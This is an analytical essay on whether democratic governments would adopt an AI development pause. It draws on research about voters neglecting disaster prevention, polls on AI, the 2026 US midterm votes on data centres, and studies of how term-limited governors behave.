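Voters learn very little from a term without a disaster. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the next AI models are dangerous, and that dangerous models would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster before the election unless the government paused development. If the government imposes a fully effective pause, there will be no disaster whether or not the models are dangerous, so voters will still put the chance of danger at 30%. If it does nothing, there is still a 94% chance of no disaster, in which case voters will lower their estimate to about 26% and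 doing nothing will look slightly wiser than before.

Unless someone can demonstrate the danger in a laboratory, voters have almost no chance of learning before the election whether a successful pause in AI development was needed. Maskin and Tirole call this chance q.

### Why extra spending can look suspicious

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) ask why democracies struggle to fund protection against climate change and natural disasters. In their model, voters are fully rational but do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention for voters' own good, yet they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

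Distrust can lead voters to remove politicians who spend on prevention, even when voters want that spending. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest, and the other 20% would use a large prevention budget to enrich their friends' companies. Voters see the size of the budget but can't tell a sound flood barrier from a useless one until a flood comes. Suppose also that 10% of honest politicians ask for a large budget, and 50% of dishonest ones do. A politician who asks for a large budget then has only a 44% chance of being honest, compared with 88% for one who keeps the budget small. An untried challenger has an 80% chance of being honest, so voters replace incumbents who ask for large budgets and re-elect the rest. Most honest politicians foresee this and keep their budgets small. In this example, 82% of incumbents win re-election, and voters go without flood barriers they would gladly have paid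 for.

Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model, unlike those a leader panders to, are right about the policy and unsure only about the politician, so better evidence of the danger would not solve the problem. Auditors who could certify that the money was well spent might help more.

An AI pause offers less money to steal than a construction programme. But voters might suspect that a leader had other motives for ordering one, such as protecting established companies from new competitors.

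### Votes in five presidential elections

The best-known test of whether voters reward prevention is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in about 3,100 counties. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. For each election, they counted spending from the previous three years.

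The study compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for the national swing, the damage the county had suffered and the governing party's previous vote share there. A county therefore cannot distort the result simply because it always floods or always votes Republican.

When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the governing party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The same increase in preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1. Voters may have rewarded preparedness a little, but almost certainly not as much as relief.

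Healy and Malhotra also found no clear effect of disaster damage on the vote. If voters had punished presidents for damage, prevention could still have helped presidents indirectly by reducing the votes they lost. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whom Healy and Malhotra cite, did find that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods.

Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help victims afterwards.

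Healy and Malhotra examined why voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on prevention. If voters had merely been unsure which president deserved the credit, they should have rewarded prevention projects that began and ended within a single term, but they did not. Very large projects did not earn votes either. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so Healy and Malhotra doubt that short-sightedness is the explanation.

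The clearest difference was that relief paid to individuals won votes and relief spent on a whole community did not. So voters may reward prevention no less than they reward other shared benefits. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded it. An AI pause would provide a shared benefit, a lower risk of disaster, and no payments to individual voters.

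Voters may appear to reward relief partly because presidents sent it to places where they were already gaining support. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the previous vote. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but a president who could also tell where his support was growing might have sent more relief there, and their control would not remove that effect.

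### How much a dollar of preparedness saved

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it achieved nothing. Healy and Malhotra estimate instead that $1 of it prevents about $15 of damage. They reached that figure in stages:

- An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
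- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra 1% costs $6.7 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

A flood barrier goes on working after that, though it wears out, and money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assume 4% interest and 6% wear a year, which come to 17% and 26% over four years. The savings from all future cycles are then worth

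7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.

The figure is much less precise than it looks. The first step of the calculation has a standard error of 0.042, which by itself puts the savings anywhere from about $3 to $27 per dollar spent. The figure is also an average over the projects that went ahead. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. But they counted only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit. Even if each dollar saved only $3, the government's neglect of preparedness would be expensive.

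### Benefits that outlast the government

By the same calculation, only about a third of the $15 comes from the first cycle of savings. The rest comes later, when another party may be in power.

Even voters who understand the value of prevention may not reward it, because its benefits can outlast the government that provided them. A finished flood barrier protects the town whoever wins the next election, so voters who look only ahead have no reason to keep the party that built it, unless they think it shows what the party will do next. The party might win more votes by leaving the barrier unfinished and promising to complete it. A government can therefore build too little protection even when it is fully answerable to its voters.

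A successor can lift an AI pause, so voters who value the pause have a reason to re-elect the government that ordered it, especially if its rival promises to end it. A short pause protects a cautious government against repeal, but it may also win that government fewer votes, because the knowledge gained during the pause lasts no matter who is elected next.

### Support for prevention in surveys

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual reading of Healy and Malhotra's result. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. Voters may favour prevention but fail to reward it because they never hear about it.

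In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said it should put relief first. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents who had read arguments for both kinds of spending preferred prevention by almost the same margin as those who had read arguments for only one. A second survey in 2023 found much the same priorities, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

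The researchers also asked respondents to imagine a governor seeking re-election. He had either increased spending on prevention or relief, funded by higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or refused to increase it in order to avoid those costs. More spending on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as more spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for him rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

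The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would have punished that governor. Survey respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, which gives some reason to think real voters are less suspicious. But the experiment did not prompt them to question the governor's motives, as an opponent's campaign would.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a sign of limited support, while Gilens and colleagues see it as strong support. Gilens and colleagues have the better case, because respondents gave preparedness a much larger share than the federal government did. By Bechtel and Mannino's figures, the government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on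 preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total.

Information about costs and benefits changed respondents' answers only slightly. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated an average of $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among those who had not read this. Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and varied its price. Cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by just under 5 points on a scale from 10 to 100.

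Support for the dam was six or seven points higher among the most patient respondents than among the least patient, a larger difference than the price made. Jacobs and Matthews had found little sign of impatience in their own survey experiment. The two results are compatible if impatience explains a small part of the opposition to long-term spending and doubt explains more. Past experience of disasters made no consistent difference to how much people would spend on preparedness.

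Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who told people what their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. This suggests that people support both, but it doesn't show that they would choose preparedness if they had to give something up.

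Anderson and her colleagues found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. The legislators also gave more weight to voters' support for relief than to their support for prevention. Legislators like these would neglect prevention even if voters were ready to reward it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials should feel emboldened to invest more.

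### Why votes and survey answers may differ

People who judged the imaginary governor knew exactly what he had done and had little else to judge him by. Voters in a presidential election have many other things to consider and may know nothing about flood control in their county. Federal preparedness spending was also so small that few people would notice it. Excluding grants to fire departments, it came to between $0.53 and $1.59 a person in the three years before each election that Healy and Malhotra studied. Voters did not reward very large projects either, which counts against this explanation, but a large project can also go unreported.

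Surveys can overstate support for prevention, because a respondent who accepts a tax rise on paper pays nothing. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for real votes on prevention and found 11 referendums that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums, on any subject, over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have reversed the comparison. Still, voters approved some expensive measures, including $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas. In California in 2006, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion told pollsters they would support a flood-prevention bond, and 64.3% of voters then voted for it.

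In a referendum, people vote on the policy itself, so no politician needs to get the credit. These results show that people will pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that a politician who provides it will win more votes.

An older study that Gilens and colleagues cite comes closer to that question. Kevin Arceneaux and Robert Stein surveyed residents of a large American city that had flooded severely shortly before a mayoral election. Most had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were associated with opposition to the mayor. A disaster can evidently make preparation visible enough to influence votes, though people who already disliked the mayor may also have been quicker to blame him for the flood.

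The evidence suggests that voters are unaware of prevention rather than hostile to it. The remedy depends on which is true. If voters don't know what officials have done, news coverage should help. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which local officials became more willing to support repairs requiring a substantial tax rise after learning that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. If voters suspect waste, publicity alone could hurt an honest official, who would need inspectors to vouch for the work.

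### Prevention without a record of disasters

Voters would hear about an AI pause on the day it began, so if they failed to reward it, not knowing about it could hardly be the reason. Healy and Malhotra's result applies more directly to preparing for a pause, which is cheap and which few voters would notice.

It would be harder to show what a pause in AI development had prevented. Healy and Malhotra used 9,332 observations to estimate how preparedness spending affects disaster damage. They could do this because disasters strike some part of the United States every year and spending varies by county. The disaster that supporters of a pause fear most has never happened, and it would not stay within one county. A national pause would also stop development everywhere in the country, so researchers would have no region without a pause to use for comparison. The AI incidents of 2026 have begun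 to provide a record, but the harms involved are much smaller.

A government therefore cannot honestly give voters figures on AI risk like the Katrina figures that Bechtel and Mannino gave their respondents. It can publish forecasts and safety test results, but specialists disagree about both. Even the Katrina figures, which compared a $7 billion loss with a $100 billion one, changed the average answer by only about $5 million out of $100 million.

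Campaigners who stress how terrible an AI disaster would be may also make a pause sound more expensive. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports an experiment with real incentives in which people assumed that costly disasters were costly to prevent, a mistake the study calls cost conflation. The price of prevention need not depend on the size of the disaster. If voters reason about AI this way, warnings of catastrophe could lead them to expect a pause to ruin the economy, or to dismiss cheaper measures as too weak to work.

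In one respect, leaders have less reason to neglect AI risk than flood risk. A president who neglects flood defences may still win votes by sending relief after a flood. A government could likewise compensate the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it could not send relief after a catastrophe from which the country never recovered.

The experiment with the governor gives the most reason to hope that voters would reward a pause, because participants could see both the policy and that it had a cost, as voters could with a pause. But the question did not give the size of the tax rise or the cuts, so the answers cannot show how large a sacrifice voters would forgive.

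## The objection that voters want AI slowed down

The earlier example of pandering involved voters who thought continued AI development was probably the better course, but many American voters now seem to disagree. In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If voters want restraint, a government that wants re-election should be pushed towards an AI pause rather than away from one.

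### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans already preferred caution before the AI incidents of 2026. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% of respondents wanted businesses to get AI right even if that slowed progress, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025 (margin of error about 2 percentage points), 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", 77% about its use to stir up political chaos and 61% about the electricity it needs, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

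Between 12 and 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that would manage the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid progress, so President Trump's main argument against slowing down persuaded few of them. But it is easy to agree with being careful, and the same voters disagreed about who should regulate AI. The technology industry itself was the most popular choice, at 28%, followed by state governments at 26% and Congress at 24%. Voters who want the industry to regulate itself may not want a government to halt its work.

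The Associated Press poll asked more directly about the purpose of a pause. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so a leader of either party could expect some support for slowing it.

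After the midterms, NDTV reported Reuters/Ipsos figures that look even stronger, with 73% of Americans believing technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society and 84% seeing AI as a threat to American workers. NDTV doesn't give the dates, sample sizes or question wording. The figures also don't show that concern about jobs has risen from 71% to 84% since August 2025, because AI could threaten workers without putting them out of work permanently.

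Some voters say they would punish politicians who block AI regulation. In December 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll it had commissioned of 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI. Only about 15% of either group would be more likely to. Demand Progress was campaigning against such a bill, and people asked about a single vote in Congress tend to give it more weight than they would on election day. Still, these answers suggest that a politician would have had little to fear from supporting AI rules.

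### Data centres in the November 2026 midterms

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their best general-election result in the House since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still undecided on 2 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

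No state or town voted on an AI pause, but communities in ten states voted on data centres. Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures, according to a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. More than half the measures were in Ohio. Outright bans there won 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

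One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them*, 2026). Voters there bound their future local governments to a restriction, just as a present-biased government would need to bind its successors.

Candidates also moved towards restrictions. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of a security consultancy. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor in the count, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium but came out for one under pressure from his Republican opponent.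 His case is a good example of electoral competition pushing a candidate towards restraint, because the pressure came from the party whose president was the industry's most prominent supporter.

### Governor Abbott's pause

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In August 2026, about three months before an election in which he was seeking a fourth term, he announced a pause on new data centres. Accounts differ on what he paused. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) describes a freeze on new connections to the electricity grid, after requests for power had passed five times the grid's record peak. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes a halt to new state permits. It also reports that Texas shut down its automatic permit system after Public Citizen, an advocacy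 group, found that the state was still issuing some permits.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium on construction and called his version a pause "in name only". She beat him by 52.8% to 45.7% in preliminary results from about 94% of precincts, according to Texas Border Business' *Gina Hinojosa Defeats Greg Abbott to Become Texas' First Latina Governor* (2026). State attorney general Ken Paxton, who had also changed his position on data centres, lost the race for an open Senate seat.

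Abbott's defeat is weak evidence that Texans recognized his pause as a gesture and wanted a real one. Hinojosa built her campaign around public education and household costs, according to KJZZ's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa wins race for Texas governor, ousting Greg Abbott* (2026). Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, said before the vote that a Democratic victory in Texas would come from anger at Trump and the federal government. Abbott might also have lost by more without the pause.

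The timing is more informative than the result. A governor who had welcomed data centres chose to restrict them before the election. The overloaded queue for grid connections gave him another reason to act that summer, so the election may not explain all of the timing.

### How many votes AI changed

Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other polls suggest a much smaller role. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked AI and data centres tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

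These results are compatible, because an issue can matter to most voters but decide very few of their votes. Someone who had already chosen the Democrats because of high prices could honestly call data centres a major factor too. The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* attributes the swing to the war with Iran, the cost of living and anger at Trump's leadership.

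A *Newsweek* analysis found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data-centre construction were the most likely to lose re-election (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Unless the analysis compared members of the same party in similar seats, it may show only that Republicans did badly everywhere.

What politicians believe about the election result may matter more than what caused it. If they are convinced that voters revolted against AI, they will act on that belief even if prices and the war decided the election. A Republican campaign memo had warned that data centres were dragging down Jon Husted, the party's senator in Ohio. If he lost and data centres got the blame, the memo predicted, politicians "will not go near the next one", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). His opponent, Sherrod Brown,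 called him "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won. Blair Levin, a telecommunications policy specialist at New York University, had told Broadband Breakfast in October that victory for Brown and defeat for Abbott would convince politicians that the revolt was real, and both happened.

The winners' first plans suggest they drew a different lesson. Congressional Democrats are preparing investigations of the Trump administration and a 100-day agenda on living costs. According to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, said Americans would be angry if Congress did nothing about affordability, healthcare and immigration, a list that did not include AI.

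### Why a vote against data centres may not be a vote for an AI pause

Many people who oppose a data centre worry about its effects on their own area. Voters in November focused on electricity demand, the size of the buildings and the community's say in approving them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common type of measure capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some restrictions last only 180 days. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

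None of these complaints requires a belief that frontier AI is dangerous, and a government could answer most of them without slowing AI. A developer could build somewhere else or pay for its own power supply. In March, AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise that data centres would not raise household electricity bills. If they keep it, voters who care only about their bills will have little reason to object, and the companies will go on training new models.

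Local nuisance explains only part of the opposition to data centres. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, told Broadband Breakfast that data centres are very unpopular although most Americans don't live next to one. He thinks people object to the buildings as "the physical manifestation of the technology". Exit polls summarised by the Cato Institute give his view some support, with 58% of voters in Ohio and 56% in Texas agreeing that AI will hurt society. A local vote on a data centre may be the only chance that voters who fear AI have to vote against it.

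The November votes therefore combined objections to a building with objections to AI, and the totals don't show how large each part was. A referendum on pausing AI without restricting data centres would separate the two. So would a poll that asked opponents of a data centre whether they would accept it if it ran on its own power and used no local water. Those who still refused would be more likely to support a pause.

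### What happens when a pause has a price

The polls that show the most support for slowing AI don't ask people to accept a specific loss. The 2025 Axios Harris question mentioned slower progress, and the Fox News question mentioned competition with China, but neither mentioned lost jobs or savings. In the Associated Press poll, most adults also said that growing the economy was highly important. They may not discover that slowing AI is incompatible with that goal until a government acts.

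Even if support for a pause held up, it might win the government few votes. Suppose 64% of voters want slower development, as in the Associated Press poll, and 2% of them would switch their vote to a government that ordered a pause. The government would gain about 1.3% of the electorate. If the economic losses turned 5% of the other voters against it, it would lose 1.8%. It would lose votes overall, even though nearly two-thirds of voters agreed with the pause's aim.

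Some analysts expected living costs to dominate in this way. Joel Thayer, who heads a technology policy group, told Broadband Breakfast before the election that voters cared more about whether they could "afford eggs" than about where a data centre was built. In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin, voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal. Concern about living costs can strengthen or weaken support for restraining AI. Democrats linked data centres to high electricity prices, which made restrictions look like a way to save money. An AI pause would bring no such saving in the short run, and falling share prices would reduce many people's retirement savings.

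Voters might also blame a pause for losses it did not cause. Levin expects the boom in AI investment to end in a crash. He argues that if Democrats had already passed AI legislation, they could be blamed for the crash whatever its real cause. He describes the two parties as playing "a game of chicken", in which each wants to show concern about AI without being responsible for the consequences. A government that believes in a pause therefore has an unusual reason to wait until after the crash, when its opponents could not blame the pause for causing it and there would be less investment left for a pause to put at risk.

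### Campaign money

Industry donors could make it politically risky to slow AI down even when voters want that. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 midterms. Mother Jones calls that the largest sum any individual has given in a single election cycle. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so one can't treat the whole amount as spending on AI policy. Data Center Resistance, an activist group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 in trying to block the ballot measures.

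*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn pro-AI spending into victories. In Ohio, a cryptocurrency group spent $55 million against Brown and failed to defeat him, though its donors were mainly concerned with cryptocurrency regulation. Critics of data centres also had money. According to KSL, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one.

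Candidates who favour AI regulation can take some comfort from this, but 2026 was a poor test of how much campaign spending matters. Many of the candidates Musk supported were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Spending may have more effect in a primary, where voters can't use party labels to choose and may know little about the candidates. It can also influence politicians even if it changes no votes. The New Republic reports that AI firms put millions of dollars into Ohio races on both sides, so they may have allies in office whichever party wins. A legislator who expects to need that money in the next election has a reason to soften a bill that the public supports.

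### What pandering predicts when restraint is popular

If most voters want AI slowed down, restraint becomes the popular choice in Maskin and Tirole's model. A leader who panders would then restrict AI even if she had good evidence that it was safe. The objection therefore reverses the prediction of the theory of pandering without refuting the theory. An incumbent who wants to win would order a pause before the election rather than leave it to a successor.

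That prediction holds only if voters want the pause itself and will accept its drawbacks. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that they want AI under control and data centres kept out of their communities, but care more about prices than about either. An incumbent therefore does best with measures that voters notice and that burden them little. She can freeze permits for data centres that nobody has started building, or limit the size of future ones, while companies go on training models in the ones they already have. Abbott's pause and the 180-day local limits both fit this description.

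Popular gestures could still slow AI by accident if enough towns and states refused new data centres. Whoever held office when computing power ran short would then have to deal with the economic effects.

A rival who offers more can also expose a politician who only wants to look cautious, as Hinojosa did in Texas and Crowley's opponent did in Wisconsin. Such competition might turn gestures into costly policy, but only as long as each further step remains popular. On data centres, it had already reached moratoriums by November 2026. An AI pause would be harder, because voters would see its economic costs at once and could not count on lower electricity bills in return.

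## What leaders do when re-election is near or ruled out

A government may refuse an AI pause because it expects to lose office or because it is pandering to voters, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Term limits help separate these motives. Most American states limit governors to two terms, so economists can compare governors who still need votes with those who don't. Governors in their last term should neglect the future more if leaders neglect it because they expect to be gone when the results arrive, and less if leaders neglect it because voters dislike the sacrifices involved.

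### Two predictions about a last term

The policy from the earlier example costs 60 now and brings a benefit of 100 one term later, which is worth 80 today with a discount factor of 0.8. For a leader who will never return to office, the out-of-office weight becomes a legacy weight, which depends on how much she wants to be remembered well. With a legacy weight of 0.8, a leader in her last term values the benefit at 64 and gains 4 by acting. A leader who can run again and has an even chance of winning values it at 72, halfway between 64 and 80, and gains 12. The table adds votes to this comparison.

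| | Legacy weight 0.6 | Legacy weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Can run again, and the policy wins votes worth 15 to her | 19 | 27 |
| Can run again, and the policy does not affect votes | 4 | 12 |
| Can run again, and the policy loses votes worth 15 to her | −11 | −3 |
| In her last term | −12 | 4 |

If the policy is unpopular, a leader with the higher legacy weight adopts it only in her last term. If the policy is popular, or voters don't notice it, a leader with the lower weight adopts it only while she can run again. So the pandering explanation predicts that last-term leaders move away from what voters wanted and towards their own opinions, which does not always mean taking better care of the future.

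Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians follow their own preferences more closely even in the first term. They call this "truthful" behaviour. Voters then learn more about the politicians they have elected and can better remove those who disagree with them.

Party loyalty complicates the test, because a leader who cannot run again may still want her party to win. This lengthens her horizon, since she cares about results that arrive under a successor from her party, but it also gives her a reason to keep pandering. Where party loyalty is strong, leaders in their last term might behave much like other leaders, whichever explanation is right.

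### Taxes and spending under American governors

*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that when a Democrat could not run again, taxes and spending changed and state income fell. According to *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons* (Seiferling, 2019), the study found that governors in a last term on average spent about $15 more per resident and collected $7–8 more in sales taxes and $9 more in income taxes. State spending averaged roughly $1,000 to $1,300 per resident over the second half of the twentieth century, at 1982 prices, so these governors spent between 1% and 2% more.

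An earlier version of the study also found that the Democratic Party appeared to do worse in elections after a Democratic governor's last term. Evidently, either party loyalty was too weak to restrain these governors or the party had no way to enforce it.

Voters tend to punish governors whose taxes and spending grow quickly. A governor who lets both rise once she no longer needs votes is doing less of what voters want, as the pandering explanation predicts. She may instead be working less hard, because holding down the cost of public services takes effort. Neither explanation depends much on how she weighs the future.

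When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the difference gradually disappeared. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, attribute this to changes in term limits. More than half of the last-term governors in the original data came from states that allowed a governor only one term, a rule that only Virginia still has. Fourteen states in their sample moved from one term to two between 1965 and 1992. After that, most last-term governors had already won re-election once, so voters had had a chance to remove the worst governors before their last term.

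An example shows how this can hide the effect of a term limit. Suppose 60% of politicians are competent. A competent governor who works hard always gets good results, a competent one who coasts gets them 70% of the time, and an incompetent one never gets them. Voters re-elect only governors with good results.

- A governor limited to a single term coasts, so the chance of good results is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.
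- A governor in a first term who can run again works hard if competent, which gives a 60% chance.
- A governor in a second and last term coasts, but voters have already removed the incompetent ones, so the chance is 70%.

Under the old rule, governors in their last term do worse than those who can run again, but under the new rule they do better, even though they still make less effort once they can't run again.

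Alt and colleagues therefore compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not, in states that changed their rules. The comparison covers 1950 to 2000 and controls for lasting differences between states, national trends and each state's own trend. Governors who could run again spent 4.8% less per resident and taxed 3.9% less. Their states' economies grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster, against an average of 2.4%. Among governors who could not run again, those in their second term spent 4.1% less and taxed 3.0% less than those in their first. Experience and the removal of weak governors thus mattered about as much as the wish for re-election.

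A state might have relaxed its term limit to keep a popular governor, which would make governors who could run again look better than they were. When Alt and colleagues excluded every governor who held office when the rule changed, most of the differences grew. The 14 states are mostly Southern, though, so governors elsewhere might respond differently.

Borrowing costs come closest to measuring neglect of the future, because lenders charge more to states with rising debts or poor management. States led by first-term governors who could run again paid about 0.06 percentage points less interest than states led by those who could not. On a debt of $1 billion, that saves a little under $600,000 a year. The difference fits the view that leaders who cannot run again take less care, but it is small.

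Other studies that Alt and colleagues review suggest that politicians can become lazier and more honest at the same time. Retiring members of the US Congress vote less often, but several studies find that they follow their own convictions more closely when they do vote. In Brazil, mayors who could run again were less corrupt than mayors who could not.

### Environmental spending and single-issue voters

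Spending on the environment is a better test, because voters disagree about it and some of its benefits come late. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) observe that most people don't vote on environmental policy, but a small group cares about little else. A governor can win that group's votes by giving it what it wants, with little risk of losing other votes.

Suppose a governor privately dislikes environmental rules, and she values another term at 8 and following her own opinion at 1. If green voters outnumber their opponents enough that pleasing them raises her chance of re-election by 15 percentage points, pleasing them is worth 1.2 to her and she does it. If she is so far ahead that their votes add only 5 points, pleasing them is worth 0.4 and she follows her own opinion. She also follows it in her last term, when their votes are worth nothing to her. Where opponents of environmental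 rules are the larger group, a governor who privately favours those rules becomes greener in her last term.

List and Sturm tested this using annual spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources in 48 states between 1970 and 2000. This spending averaged $27 per resident, just under 2% of state spending. They classed eight states as green because these had the largest shares of people who belonged to Greenpeace, the Sierra Club or the National Wildlife Federation. They then measured how spending changed when a governor could not run again.

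| | Average change in a last term | Change if the governor had barely won the last election | Share of the last vote at which the change disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight green states | −6.3% | −20% | About 65% |
| Other states | About +4% | +9% | About 70% |

Spending rose in most states and fell only where environmental groups were strong, whereas short horizons alone would have lowered it everywhere. Governors who had won easily behaved the same in their last term as before, which also suggests that votes were the reason for the difference. Where environmental groups were strong, elections had been making governors do more for the environment than they privately wanted.

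The fall in green states is also striking because voters there are more likely to re-elect governors who truly favour environmental spending, which should make second-term governors greener than average.

The figure for green states is nevertheless based on very few states. List and Sturm count four of the eight as having no term limit in this period. Of the others, Maine and Oregon had limits throughout, while California and Colorado adopted theirs only in 1990. A handful of governors could therefore account for much of the 20% fall. People also enjoy parks and fishing grounds right away, so not all of this money is an investment in the future.

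Fredriksson, Wang and Mamun (2011), in *Are politicians office or policy motivated?*, compared environmental spending under Democratic and Republican governors. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares places where one party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost, since such places are otherwise much alike. Spending did not differ significantly by party among governors who could run again, but it did among those in their last term. Fredriksson and colleagues conclude that governors mainly want office and "lack character".

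That judgement seems too harsh. Governors who cared only about office would have no reason to diverge by party once they could not run again. The divergence shows that they had opinions of their own and set them aside while they needed votes, as governors do in List and Sturm's model. The party comparison also shows that last-term policy varies with the leader's own views. A president who believed that faster AI development would save lives might use the freedom of a last term to remove restrictions that voters wanted.

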